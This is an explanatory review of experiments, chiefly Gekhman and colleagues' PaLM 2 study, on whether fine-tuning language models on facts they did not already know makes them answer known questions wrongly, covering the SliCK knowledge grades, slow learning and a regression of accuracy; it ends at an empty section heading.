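# Does fine-tuning a language model on facts it does not know make it hallucinate more? The experimental evidence

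## Known facts, unknown facts and what counts as a hallucination

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce false statements that read as fluently as true ones. Researchers call these hallucinations. One suspected cause is fine-tuning, a later stage of training in which developers train the model on example answers written by people or other models. Some of those answers contain facts that the model did not learn earlier. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this suspicion under controlled conditions in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They found that a model learns such facts slowly and, as it learns them, starts giving wrong answers to other questions that it could answer before.

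### Two stages of training

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a model processes a very large body of text and learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Good prediction requires facts as well as grammar, since the word that follows "The capital of France is" depends on a fact about France. By the end of pre-training, the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) hold a great deal of factual information, but nobody has a list of the facts they contain.

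A pre-trained model continues text, so when given a question it may answer or write several more questions, since both are natural continuations, as Goldberg (2023) explains in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. To make it answer, developers use supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect example prompts, pair each with the desired answer, and continue training the model to predict the next token on these pairs. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a factual example teaches the model how to answer and also trains it to produce a particular claim. Developers who only want to teach the model how to answer therefore also train it on the claim.

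Fine-tuning sets are small compared with pre-training text, and training can pass through them many times. Each pass is called an epoch. A model has fitted an example once it reproduces that example's answer, and training has converged when the model has fitted every example. Researchers can test the model on separate questions after each epoch to compare what it has gained from the training examples with what it has lost elsewhere.

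### When a model knows a fact

The experiments need facts simple enough to count, so most use facts with three parts: a subject, a relation and an answer, as in (Paris, country, France). Each fact becomes a question, in this case "Where is Paris located?", and the correct answer is "France". Gekhman and colleagues took their questions from EntityQuestions, a public collection of questions made from entries in the database Wikidata, such as where a place is, whom a person married or which label represents a musician. The model answers closed-book, meaning it has no documents to consult, so a correct answer has to come from its parameters or from a lucky guess.

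In this work, a model "knows" an answer if it gives that answer when asked. But the answer can depend on how each token is chosen. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which yields the model's top answer. Sampling draws a token at random, with more probable tokens drawn more often, so repeated attempts can yield different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens, and at temperature zero sampling reduces to greedy decoding.

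Whether a model appears to know a fact also depends on the prompt. A pre-trained model needs a few solved examples before the question to show it the format, and a different choice of examples can change even its greedy answer. The model that Gekhman and colleagues studied, when asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, answered Belmopan with some sets of examples and Punta Gorda, the correct answer, with others.

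Repeated questioning therefore finds knowledge that a single attempt would miss. When the researchers asked what kind of work Scott McGrew does, the greedy answers, which included "film director" and "actor", were all wrong, but the correct answer, "journalist", appeared among the samples. When they asked where a place called Benedict is, the answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the correct one, Hubbard County. Gekhman and colleagues class a question as Known if the model answers it correctly on any attempt and Unknown otherwise, and they sort the Known questions further by how reliably the model answers them. A question can be classed as Unknown by mistake, since the model might have answered it correctly on a further attempt.

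Their scoring adds a little error because it counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer. When the researchers read 100 answers that had failed this test, they found that 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases of the right answer, and four gave the right answer at a finer or coarser level of detail.

### The conjecture behind the experiments

Before anyone ran such tests, several researchers had argued that training a model to state facts it does not know may teach it to make unfounded claims. Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*, reasoned that a model trained to imitate people who know more than it does will guess at what it does not know and act on the guess as confidently as they act on their knowledge. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the idea to fine-tuning in a 2023 talk. In his example, reported by The Decoder, the fine-tuning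 data pair a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the correct answer, "Solo". If the model did not learn that answer in pre-training, the example trains it to answer a question without knowing the answer.

Goldberg, who credits Schulman's talk, stated explicitly that training a model on answers it does not know does harm only if the model generalises from them, because it then learns to make answers up. He regarded it as harmless if the model simply memorises each question and answer. His argument does not settle which of these a real model will do. One reader, unpersuaded, commented under the post, citing a figure from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper in which supervised fine-tuning seemed to reduce hallucination, and asked for empirical evidence to the contrary.

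Controlled tests came only in 2024. Huang and colleagues, in a survey that Gekhman and colleagues cite, attribute the delay partly to the difficulty of establishing what a model knows. Gekhman and colleagues list three other studies from about the same time whose results agree with theirs. Ghosal and colleagues compared training on well-known facts with training on unpopular ones. Lin and colleagues compared training on text that a pre-trained model had written unaided with training on text it had written with the help of retrieved documents. Ren and colleagues used multiple-choice questions. By August 2026, Becker and colleagues described it as established that fine-tuning on claims beyond a model's knowledge drives hallucination. How much that statement covers depends on what "hallucination" means.

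### Two meanings of hallucination

Becker and colleagues define factuality hallucinations as generated claims that contradict real-world facts. This excludes a separate error, where a model contradicts a document the user supplied, as when a summary misstates its source. Closed-book questions come with no document, so only factual errors can arise.

Gekhman and colleagues define a hallucination more narrowly, as a wrong answer after fine-tuning to a question whose answer the model knew before. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition. Because the definition depends on what the model knew before fine-tuning, it cannot be applied to an answer in isolation. If a model places Benedict in Louisiana both before and after fine-tuning, the answer is false and may well mislead a user, but these studies do not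 count it because fine-tuning did not make the model lose any knowledge. They would count the error if a model placed Paris in France before fine-tuning and in Belgium afterwards.

The two teams differ in how reliably the model must have answered a question before fine-tuning for a later error to count as damage. Gekhman and colleagues include questions that the model got right on only a few attempts. In their main experiments, Kaplan and colleagues include only questions that the model answered correctly with every prompt they tried, so a later error means the model has lost an answer it used to give reliably.

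Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, use "hallucination" in a different sense. They train small models on biographies of invented people, each with attributes such as a birthplace and an employer, and then test the models on other invented people who are not in the training text. The models have no information about where these people were born, so the best they can do is spread their probability over the possible birthplaces according to how common each one is. Zucchet and colleagues call this level of performance the no-knowledge baseline. In their sense, a model hallucinates when it confidently predicts particular values for a person who was not in its training text, and so scores worse than that baseline.

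They measure this by the loss, which for a single-token answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct value, so lower is better. In a made-up world where everyone comes from one of four equally common cities, a model that gives each city a probability of 0.25 has a loss of −ln 0.25, or about 1.39, for every person it does not know. This is the baseline. A second model gives 0.85 to one city and 0.05 to each of the others, but the city it ranks highest is unrelated to where the person comes from. That city is correct a quarter of the time, giving a loss of 0.16, and the rest of the time the loss is 3.00. The average is 2.29, well above the baseline. Yet if both models had to name a city, each would be right about a quarter of the time, so accuracy cannot detect this kind of hallucination, which is a fault in the model's confidence.

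Zucchet and colleagues found that this overconfidence about strangers appears during pre-training, soon after the model starts to learn facts about the people in its training text. The model was still less confident about strangers than about people it had seen. The researchers also fine-tuned their models on new people and measured how much this damaged the models' knowledge of the original people, but they treat that damage as a separate effect. Kaplan and colleagues later blurred the difference by citing this work among their sources for defining hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model once got right.

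Goldberg was worried about made-up answers to questions outside a model's knowledge, whereas most of the fine-tuning experiments count new errors on questions inside it. The two are plausibly linked, because a model that has learned to answer without drawing on its stored facts should start to miss questions it could have answered. But the same errors would appear if new facts simply damaged old ones, even if the model had not learned to guess. A rise in errors on known questions is therefore compatible with the conjecture but does not prove it.

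### Why test accuracy can stand for hallucination

Gekhman and colleagues report their main results as accuracy on a whole test set, which mixes known and unknown questions. They argue that when one fine-tuned model scores lower than another, the difference is mostly due to hallucinations, as they define the term.

The argument holds only if fine-tuning does not teach the model any of the test answers, so the researchers removed training examples that overlapped with the test set, about 2% of the original training questions. Otherwise, a name like Bruce Smith could appear in both a training question about his occupation and a test question about his birthplace. After the removal, test questions that were unknown before fine-tuning should stay unknown. Every fine-tuned version of the model fails these questions alike, so any difference between the versions' scores must come from the questions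 that were known.

Suppose a pre-trained model knew the answers to 60 of the 100 questions on a test. The invented numbers below are for two fine-tuned versions of that model, one trained for a few epochs and the other for many.

| Version of the model | Correct among the 60 known | Correct among the 40 unknown | Test accuracy | Wrong answers to known questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few epochs | 54 | 0 | 54% | 6 |
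| Many epochs | 42 | 0 | 42% | 18 |

Accuracy falls by 12 percentage points and the number of hallucinations rises by 12. The fall in overall accuracy understates the loss on known questions, because the total also includes 40 unknown questions. Among the 60 known questions, 12 fewer correct answers is a fall of 20 percentage points. In the real test set, 7,019 of 10,481 questions (67%) were Known, so a one-point fall in overall accuracy corresponds to a fall of about one and a half points on known questions.

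The zeros in the table are slightly idealised. When Gekhman and colleagues broke down their results by question type, the fine-tuned models got at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right. The argument also assumes that the model always attempts an answer, since a model that replied "I don't know" would lose accuracy without asserting anything false. The researchers checked this for a model trained on an equal mix of Known and Unknown examples, all with ordinary answers, and found that it attempted every test question.

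More seriously, the comparison works between the two fine-tuned versions but works poorly against the original 60 questions. The pre-trained model got some of those 60 right only occasionally, so the first version's six errors may include questions it would usually have missed anyway, and they do not measure damage from fine-tuning. The difference between the versions is also a net figure, so twelve more errors could mean twelve lost answers, or fifteen lost and three gained. Kaplan and colleagues largely avoid both problems by testing only on questions the model reliably answered correctly before fine-tuning, but their results tell us less about facts that a model gets right only some of the time.

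Neither design can show what happened to a lost fact inside the model. Gekhman and colleagues say the model may have forgotten the answer completely, or may still encode something of it but answer wrongly. They count both as hallucinations and leave separating them to later research. Kaplan and colleagues allow that some of the errors they observe may be failures to recall facts the model still stores. A user who asks once gets a wrong answer either way, but the difference matters to a developer because a better prompt might recover a stored fact, while the model would have to relearn an erased one.

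## The closed-book question experiment and the slow learning of unknown facts

To show that unknown facts cause errors after fine-tuning, researchers have to vary the number of unknown facts in the training set and keep everything else the same. Gekhman and colleagues did this in an experiment they presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP in November 2024. They used a single model, PaLM 2-S, the middle of the five sizes in Google's PaLM 2 family, and started from the base version, which had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions.

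### Choosing and sorting the questions

The researchers randomly picked 12 of the 24 relations in the EntityQuestions collection for training and testing, including a place's location, a person's birthplace and spouse, and a musician's record label. They reserved seven of the other 12 for a separate test on relations absent from the fine-tuning data, and discarded the remaining five because they were too similar to the training relations. For example, answering where someone died may draw on the same knowledge as answering where that person was born.

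They then dropped every question with more than one correct answer, about 4% of the total. According to the paper, removing the overlap with the test set left the training and test sets with no subjects or answers in common. This cannot be literally true of the answers, because 7,890 training questions and 996 test questions ask which country something is in, and the same countries must appear in both. But keeping the subjects separate is enough to ensure that training does not teach the tested facts.

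This left 81,700 training questions. To find out which ones the base model could already answer, the researchers asked it each question 170 times, a procedure they named SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). They assembled ten prompts for each relation, each with a different set of four solved examples of the same kind of question. With each prompt, the model gave one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers at a temperature of 0.5. The researchers graded each question by how many of the ten greedy answers and how many of the 160 sampled answers were correct.

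| Grade | Correct greedy answers (of 10) | Correct sampled answers (of 160) | Training questions | Test accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All | Any number | 19,528 | 98.0% |
| MaybeKnown | Some | Any number | 20,674 | 67.6% |
| WeaklyKnown | None | At least one | 13,825 | 14.1% |
| Unknown | None | None | 27,673 | 1.8% |

The first three grades make up the Known questions. The last column comes from a model fine-tuned on all four grades in their natural proportions and tested at its best epoch.

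One question asks what kind of work Scott McGrew does, and the reference answer is "journalist". One of the prompts for occupations gives four solved examples (Nicolas Roeg, film director; Crystal Geoffré, actor; Maurice Blondel, philosopher; Javier de Burgos, politician) and then asks about a new person. None of the ten greedy answers about McGrew is "journalist", so the greedy score is 0, which rules out HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown. "Journalist" does appear among the 160 sampled answers, alongside wrong ones such as "musician", so the sampled score is above 0 and the question is WeaklyKnown. If none of the sampled answers had been correct either, the question would have been Unknown.

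One correct sample is weak evidence that a model knows a fact. Gekhman and colleagues reason that a model which sometimes gives the right answer must have some association with the fact, but a model that guesses common occupations for unfamiliar names would also sometimes answer "journalist" correctly. Some questions are probably classed as WeaklyKnown because of lucky guesses, especially in relations where a few answers are very common.

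### How far to trust the Unknown label

The opposite mistake, labelling a fact Unknown when the model knows it, matters more because the experiment relies on Unknown examples being new to the model. Strict scoring causes a few of these errors. When the researchers checked 100 rejected answers by hand, ten were acceptable variants. A stronger check is the accuracy of fine-tuned models on the Unknown test questions, whose answers no training example had taught. That accuracy never exceeded 3.2%, so the researchers take about 3% as the upper limit on mislabelled questions.

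The researchers also compared SliCK with P(True), a method from earlier work by Kadavath and colleagues. P(True) shows the model a question with a proposed answer and measures the probability the model assigns to that answer being true. The researchers classified questions as unknown when this probability was low for the correct answer. When both methods classified the same share of test questions as unknown, the fine-tuned model could answer far more of those chosen by P(True) than of those chosen by SliCK. SliCK also put more answerable questions in its Unknown group when it used fewer than ten prompts. The researchers call the comparison preliminary, but it supports using the extra computation needed to ask each question so many times.

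Other teams have since reused the grades, sometimes in a simpler form. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) drops WeaklyKnown and keeps the other three. Li, Fu and colleagues applied all four to 169,164 questions with Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B in *Gradual Learning* (2024). They sorted the questions twice without any training in between and found that some changed grade by chance.

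Li and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on MaybeKnown questions only and sorted all the questions again. With Qwen2-7B, 2,459 of the 71,855 Unknown questions (3.4%) had moved up to MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown, although the model had never trained on them. With Llama 3 8B, 5,561 of 67,324 (8.3%) had moved up. They suggest that the models inferred these answers from related facts. Chance must account for some of the movement, and their scoring was looser, since they accepted any output that contained the correct answer. But the Llama figure suggests that the 3% estimate for PaLM 2-S may not apply to other models.

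Even extensive repeated questioning can miss some of what a model knows, because a model may store a fact and never produce it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models, and trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier scored the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

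Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found a similar gap with a different method. They gave models the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact and checked whether they could supply the fact itself. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could do this for 95–98% of 2,150 facts, but they failed to recall 25–33% when they had to answer without the text and without reasoning first. The recall test was demanding: a model had to answer four questions about each fact, two of them in reverse. A model may therefore fail the test on a fact that is far from Unknown in the SliCK sense.

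"Unknown" therefore means that the model did not give the answer in 170 attempts, though some trace of the fact may still exist in its parameters. If some Unknown examples are stored facts that the model cannot yet recall, it should fit them sooner than truly new ones, so the experiment probably understates how slowly the model learns new facts.

### Why the facts are real

Using invented facts would have made the sorting unnecessary, since they can't have appeared in any model's pre-training data. Gekhman and colleagues considered this early on but decided against it, because both ways of inventing a fact change the problem.

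One way to create facts a model does not know is to make up both the subject and the answer. This covers only the case in which the model learns about an unfamiliar subject, but most new facts are about subjects it has already seen. For example, a model may know of Barack Obama but not know where he was born. The other way is to attach a false answer to a real subject, such as by training the model to say that Obama was born in London. If the model already knows that he was born in Honolulu, this replaces an old fact rather than adding a new one.

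Real facts avoid both problems, but their labels are only approximately right. Labeling the full collection also took more than 15 million model answers, which is one reason the researchers tested only one model. Later teams, including Zucchet and colleagues, used invented people despite the drawbacks so that they could be certain what a model had seen.

### Training sets that differ in one respect

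Every training set in the experiment contained 6,142 questions, and the share of Unknown ones ranged from none to all. The model knew some relations much better than others. In the training collection, 53% of the questions about birthplaces were Unknown, compared with 5% of those about which country something is in. If the researchers had added Unknown questions at random, the sets with more of them would also have had more questions about birthplaces. They therefore kept the number of questions per relation the same in every set and applied the chosen share of Unknown questions within each relation.

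For each relation, the researchers found the grade with the fewest questions and used that number. For birthplaces the smallest grade was HighlyKnown, with 369 questions, and for countries it was Unknown, with 364. The numbers for the twelve relations add up to 6,142. This let the researchers build a set of the same size from any single grade, with the same balance of relations, for a separate comparison of the grades.

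Because the total number of examples was fixed, each added Unknown example replaced a Known one. A model trained on many Unknown examples might do worse merely because its training set contained fewer useful ones. As a control, the researchers also trained on each set with the Unknown examples removed and not replaced.

Fine-tuning updated all of the model's parameters. The training prompt contained only an instruction to answer and the question, with no solved examples. Training ran for 50 epochs in batches of 128 examples, or 48 updates per epoch and 2,400 in total. After each epoch the researchers measured accuracy on a development set, a separate group of questions used to choose the best epoch. They reached the same conclusions with learning rates (the size of each update) ten times higher and ten times lower.

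### Known examples first, unknown ones later

The best epoch was usually between the fifth and the tenth. By then, in every mixture, the model had fitted most of the Known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. By epoch 50 it had fitted every example of both kinds.

Part of the pattern at the best epoch follows from how the researchers chose that epoch. Learning where Benedict is does not help a model answer development questions about other places, and development accuracy fell as the model fitted more of the Unknown examples. An epoch with a high development score is therefore likely to come before the model has fitted many Unknown examples. The whole course of training provides better evidence of slow learning. In the set that was half Known and half Unknown, accuracy rose much faster on the Known examples from the start.

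Kaplan and colleagues found the same order in 2026 with Qwen 2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They sorted questions using 20 prompts, each with three examples, and left out the two middle grades. They used four relations in which the model reliably knew at least 30% of the answers: the country of a place, the capital of a country, and the language and country of origin of a creative work. Their main training set had 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown examples.

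The smaller Qwen model answered the Known examples almost perfectly after one or two epochs. Its accuracy on the Unknown examples rose afterwards and ended at about 95%. The two larger models also learned the Known examples within the first few epochs and the Unknown ones later.

The epoch counts of the two studies are not comparable. Kaplan and colleagues trained in batches of 16, so one pass through their 16,000 examples took 1,000 updates, more than PaLM 2-S received in 20 epochs. Their learning rate was also five times higher. Their Known examples were all questions the model reliably answered before fine-tuning, whereas those of Gekhman and colleagues included questions their model hardly ever got right. The difference between "one or two epochs" and "five to ten" therefore reveals little about the models. In both studies, however, the models fitted the Known examples first.

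Newness might not be the only reason for the delay. Within one relation, the answers to Unknown questions may be rarer or longer names, such as Hubbard County, and a model might take longer to learn to produce these even if it had already learned how they relate to the subject. The comparison on PaLM 2-S does not rule this out. The repetition makes it less likely to be the full explanation, because the answers in three of its four relations are countries or languages, common words that certainly appeared in the models' training data.

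### Why a known fact may take less training

The model probably learns Unknown examples more slowly because they require it to learn more. The base model does well on Known questions when the prompt contains solved examples, but the fine-tuning prompt contains none, so the model first has to learn to reply with a short answer. This format is the same for every question, and learning it may be enough for a Known example. An Unknown example also requires the model to learn a new association between one subject and one answer.

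A made-up example shows how this affects training. Suppose that before fine-tuning, the model has a 1% chance of replying to a bare question with a short answer. When it does, it answers a Known question correctly 90% of the time and an Unknown question correctly 0.1% of the time. The loss is the negative logarithm of the overall probability of the correct answer.

| | Known example | Unknown example |
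|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, loss 4.7 | 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, loss 11.5 |
| After the model has learned the format | 0.9, loss 0.1 | 0.001, loss 6.9 |

Learning the format lowers both losses by 4.6, which removes nearly all of the Known example's loss but leaves most of the Unknown example's. Thousands of examples teach the model the shared format, but only one example in the set can teach it that Benedict is in Hubbard County.

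A result from Kaplan and colleagues fits this account. During the first epochs, the model reached 93% accuracy on known questions that were held out of training. Memorising the training examples one by one would not have helped it answer these questions, so it must have learned something more general.

The other result comes from training only part of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Language models of this type alternate attention layers, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, with feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately. When the researchers updated only the feed-forward layers, accuracy reached 99.7% on the Known training examples and 94.1% on the Unknown ones. When they updated only the attention layers, it reached 94.6% and 1.0%, so a model can evidently learn the format while learning almost none of the new facts.

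Attention layers have fewer parameters than feed-forward layers, but this difference cannot fully explain the result. Kaplan and colleagues also tested LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small number of added parameters throughout it, and accuracy on the Unknown examples still reached about 95%. The experiment does not prove that format and facts stay separate in ordinary fine-tuning, where both kinds of layer change together.

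### Slow learning and inability

Gekhman and colleagues write that language models "struggle" to acquire new knowledge through fine-tuning, and explain in a note that they mean slow convergence. PaLM 2-S did eventually fit every Unknown example in their experiments. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, likewise report that 20 epochs were enough for their models to learn most of the training facts, including unknown ones about invented people. They regard one to five epochs as typical in practice. A model trained this briefly may learn the format but only some of the new facts. How many it learns also depends on the learning rate and batch size.

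Even when a model has fitted an example, this shows only that it can correctly answer the question it trained on. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested whether six Qwen and Llama models could use new facts for more than that. The facts came from a biomedical database and an academic one, and the models correctly answered at most about 6% of questions of this kind before training.

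For example, a model learned from separate questions that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The researchers then asked it which drug targets genes expressed in the embryo. After fine-tuning, the models recalled 97–100% of the memorised answers but solved only 5–18% of these two-step questions. They solved 77–98% of questions about what two memorised facts had in common, because the correct answer was often one they had already trained on.

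The model sometimes failed even when it had the information. Dai and colleagues copied its internal representation of the subject from one layer to another while it worked on a two-step question. When they chose the layers by checking which gave the correct answer, accuracy rose to 18–54%, so this is an upper limit on what such copying can recover. The result suggests that the model had stored many of the facts in a form that its later processing could not use. Some of the difficulty may also come from two-step questions in general and have little to do with how recently the model learned the facts.

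Reversing a memorised fact can be just as hard. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports that, after ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy was 0.01 on questions that reversed a memorised fact, such as asking who X's child is after training on "X is the mother of Y". Accuracy was 1 when the prompt included the original facts. The paper also found that, with further training, models can still use memorised facts for reasoning.

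The wording of the training examples makes a large difference here. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3 models invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked questions such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Lenient grading accepted any reply that stated the relevant fact, while strict grading required the correct conclusion, that the vessel would melt.

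When training repeated each fact in two fixed formats, lenient scores were 26–28 percentage points above strict ones. The models could often state a fact without being able to apply it. With 24 varied examples per fact, the gap shrank to 3–4 points. Even after 192 training steps on the repeated statements, the models showed no consistent improvement on questions that required them to use the fact. Varied wording cut the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4 even when the examples included no worked applications.

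Gekhman and colleagues showed PaLM 2-S each fact as one question in one wording, up to 50 times. This is closer to the repetitive training of O'Neill and colleagues than to varied training. Many of the facts the model had fitted by epoch 50 may therefore have been of little use beyond the original question, but the experiment did not test this.

### Does fine-tuning teach only style?

The slow learning of unknown facts also bears on the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). The hypothesis is that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that alignment, the later training that makes it behave as an assistant, mainly teaches it which format to use with people. In support, they showed that fine-tuning on 1,000 well-chosen examples could produce a competitive assistant.

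Up to its best epoch, PaLM 2-S behaved much as the hypothesis predicts: it had learned to answer in the required way and had fitted few new facts. With longer training, it learned thousands of new answers. The hypothesis therefore describes what a short run mostly does, but the experiment gives no reason to think that fine-tuning can do nothing else. A defender could argue that a memorised answer is not yet knowledge, and the two-step results give this some support. But the models that O'Neill and colleagues trained on varied examples could apply their new facts, which is hard to describe as a change of style.

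Gekhman and colleagues accept half of the hypothesis, that most knowledge comes from pre-training. But they found that the choice of Known training examples affected how well the model used what it already knew. Their answer format was simpler than LIMA's and their training set was six times larger, so if only style mattered, any set of Known examples should have been enough.

Studies of other tasks are consistent with this. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra et al., 2024) found that improvements in style and formatting levelled off after about 100 examples, while performance on tasks such as mathematics kept rising with more data. It also found that models that had already had such training could learn and use facts from after their pre-training data ended. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to isolate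 the superficial part of alignment and add it to a base model. This made the model safer and less toxic, but it still fell short of the fully aligned model in mathematics and in answering questions truthfully.

Some of the disagreement comes from loosely defined terms, as Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They propose measuring a task's difficulty by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many hard tasks, this program is very short if it can use a pre-trained model. In their experiments on mathematics, translation and instruction following, programs as small as 151 kilobytes achieved strong results on some tasks.

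In the question experiment, this measure separates learning to reply with a short answer from learning new facts. An instruction to reply with a short answer has the same length however many questions follow, but a program that makes the model give answers missing from its parameters has to contain those answers, so it grows with every fact added.

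## Accuracy on known facts falls as unknown facts are learned

The PaLM 2 model eventually fitted every Unknown example it trained on, but it got worse at answering other questions as it did so. Gekhman and colleagues tested each fine-tuned version on 10,481 questions about the same twelve relations. The more Unknown examples a training set contained, the lower the model scored, both at its best epoch and later. Training beyond the best epoch usually lowered the score further, especially for the sets with the most Unknown examples. The drop was as large as 14 percentage points, depending on the mixture and the length of training.

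When half the training examples were Known and half Unknown, the model answered 43.0% of the test questions correctly at its best epoch. After 50 epochs, when it had fitted every training example, it answered 38.8% correctly, which is about 440 fewer questions. Nearly all of this loss was on the 7,019 Known test questions, because fine-tuning taught the model almost none of the answers to the Unknown ones. Its accuracy on the Known questions fell by about 6 percentage points.

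### Harmful or merely useless

The sets with more Unknown examples also had fewer Known ones, so their scores could be lower because the Unknown examples did harm or simply because there were fewer Known ones.

To distinguish between the two explanations, the researchers ran controls in which they deleted the Unknown examples from each set. This left 3,071 Known examples in the half-and-half set and about 4,600 in a set that had been one quarter Unknown. Deleting the Unknown examples should raise the score if they do damage and leave it unchanged if they have no effect.

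At the best epoch, deleting the Unknown examples made almost no difference, so models trained on sets with more Unknown examples must have scored lower because those sets had fewer Known ones. At convergence, the Unknown examples themselves reduced accuracy. Models trained with them scored well below models trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples.

The two results are consistent because the model fits most of the Unknown examples only after its best epoch. Unknown examples seem to do little harm the first few times the model sees them, and most of their harm as it learns the answers.

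The shortened sets also help to rule out ordinary overfitting, in which a model that repeats the same examples many times becomes worse at everything else. Models trained only on Known examples lost very little accuracy between their best epoch and the fiftieth. Some of these models had trained less, because shortening the half-and-half set cut the updates per epoch from 48 to 24. This is unlikely to explain the result, since long training also did little harm with the original all-Known set, which had 6,142 examples and gave the full 48 updates.

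### A formula for accuracy

Gekhman and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of example contributed. After every epoch of every run, they recorded the model's test accuracy, how many Known examples it had fitted and how many Unknown ones. They used linear regression, which finds the weighted sum that best predicts one quantity from others, and obtained this formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (Known examples fitted / all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples fitted / all examples)

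Accuracy is in percent, and "all examples" means the whole training set, so neither fraction can exceed 0.5 when half the set is Known and half is Unknown. Suppose a model fits another 614 examples, a tenth of the set. Its predicted accuracy rises by 0.73 points (about 77 more correct answers on the test) if they are Known, and falls by 0.83 points (about 87 fewer) if they are Unknown. Fitting an Unknown example therefore hurts accuracy slightly more than fitting a Known one helps.

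For the half-and-half set at convergence, both fractions are 0.5, and the formula gives 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15 = 36.4. We have to assume the fractions for the best epoch, because we know from the paper only that the model had by then fitted most Known examples and a small fraction of the Unknown ones. If it had fitted all the Known examples and a tenth of the Unknown ones, the fractions are 0.5 and 0.05, and the formula gives 36.9 + 3.65 − 0.42 = 40.1. The table compares these results with the measured accuracies and also includes the set of only Unknown examples.

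| Training set and stage | Known fitted / all | Unknown fitted / all | Accuracy from the formula | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half and half, best epoch | 0.50 (assumed) | 0.05 (assumed) | 40.1% | 43.0% |
| Half and half, convergence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 36.4% | 38.8% |
| All Unknown, convergence | 0 | 1.00 | 28.6% | 25.8% |

For the half-and-half set, the formula predicts a 3.7-point drop in accuracy, close to the measured 4.2, but it underestimates peak accuracy by 2.9 points. Changing the assumption cannot close that gap, because the formula gives only 40.55% even for a model that has fitted every Known example and no Unknown ones.

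For the all-Unknown set, the formula instead overestimates accuracy by 2.8 points. Measured accuracy falls by 13.0 points between the last two rows of the table, but the formula predicts a fall of only 7.8.

### Is the damage linear?

The paper's abstract states that Unknown examples, once learned, "linearly increase the model's tendency to hallucinate". The regression has an R² of 0.86, so it accounts for 86% of the variation in the recorded accuracies. This is strong evidence that accuracy falls as the model fits more Unknown examples, but weaker evidence that the fall is linear, because a straight line can fit a curve very well. For y = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best straight line has an R² of 0.94.

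The number of data points also overstates the evidence, because each one is a single epoch of a run, and a model at epoch 31 is nearly the same as at epoch 30. Early in a run, the counts of fitted Known and Unknown examples rise together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to a change in accuracy. Later, the model has no Known examples left to fit, and only the Unknown count keeps rising. The effect of fitting Unknown examples is then hard to separate from the effect of training for longer.

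Comparing runs with different mixtures helps to separate these effects, as do the runs without Unknown examples, in which long training reduced accuracy only slightly. This evidence makes it likely that the Unknown coefficient is negative, but doesn't establish that its magnitude is 8.3 or that it stays the same from the first Unknown example to the last.

Dang and colleagues examined more directly how accuracy changes as the share of unknown facts grows, mainly with Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained the model on four types of fact, three of them entirely known. For the fourth type, they replaced 5%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the known examples with unknown ones. Accuracy declined gradually, then dropped sharply once unknown examples made up most of the fourth type. They found this pattern with invented people and a similar one with real questions from EntityQuestions.

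These results do not contradict the formula outright, because Dang and colleagues varied the share of unknown examples in the data, while the formula uses the number of them the model has fitted. In the experiments with invented people, the model could answer only about half of the unknown training questions after the usual three epochs.

A second version of their experiment is harder to reconcile with the formula. They also removed the remaining known examples of the fourth type, so that the model saw only unknown ones. Accuracy then fell much faster, and even a small number of unknown examples did severe damage. Some of this loss may reflect the lack of any known examples of that type. But according to the formula, an Unknown example does the same harm whatever other examples are in the set, and here the harm seems to depend on whether known examples of the same type accompany it.

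The PaLM 2 experiment could hardly have detected such an effect, because within each training set all twelve relations had the same share of Unknown examples. Only the all-Unknown set had relations without any Known examples, and the formula's prediction for that set was too high. This is consistent with what Dang and colleagues found, but one set is not enough to confirm it.

### Training with and without the unknown facts

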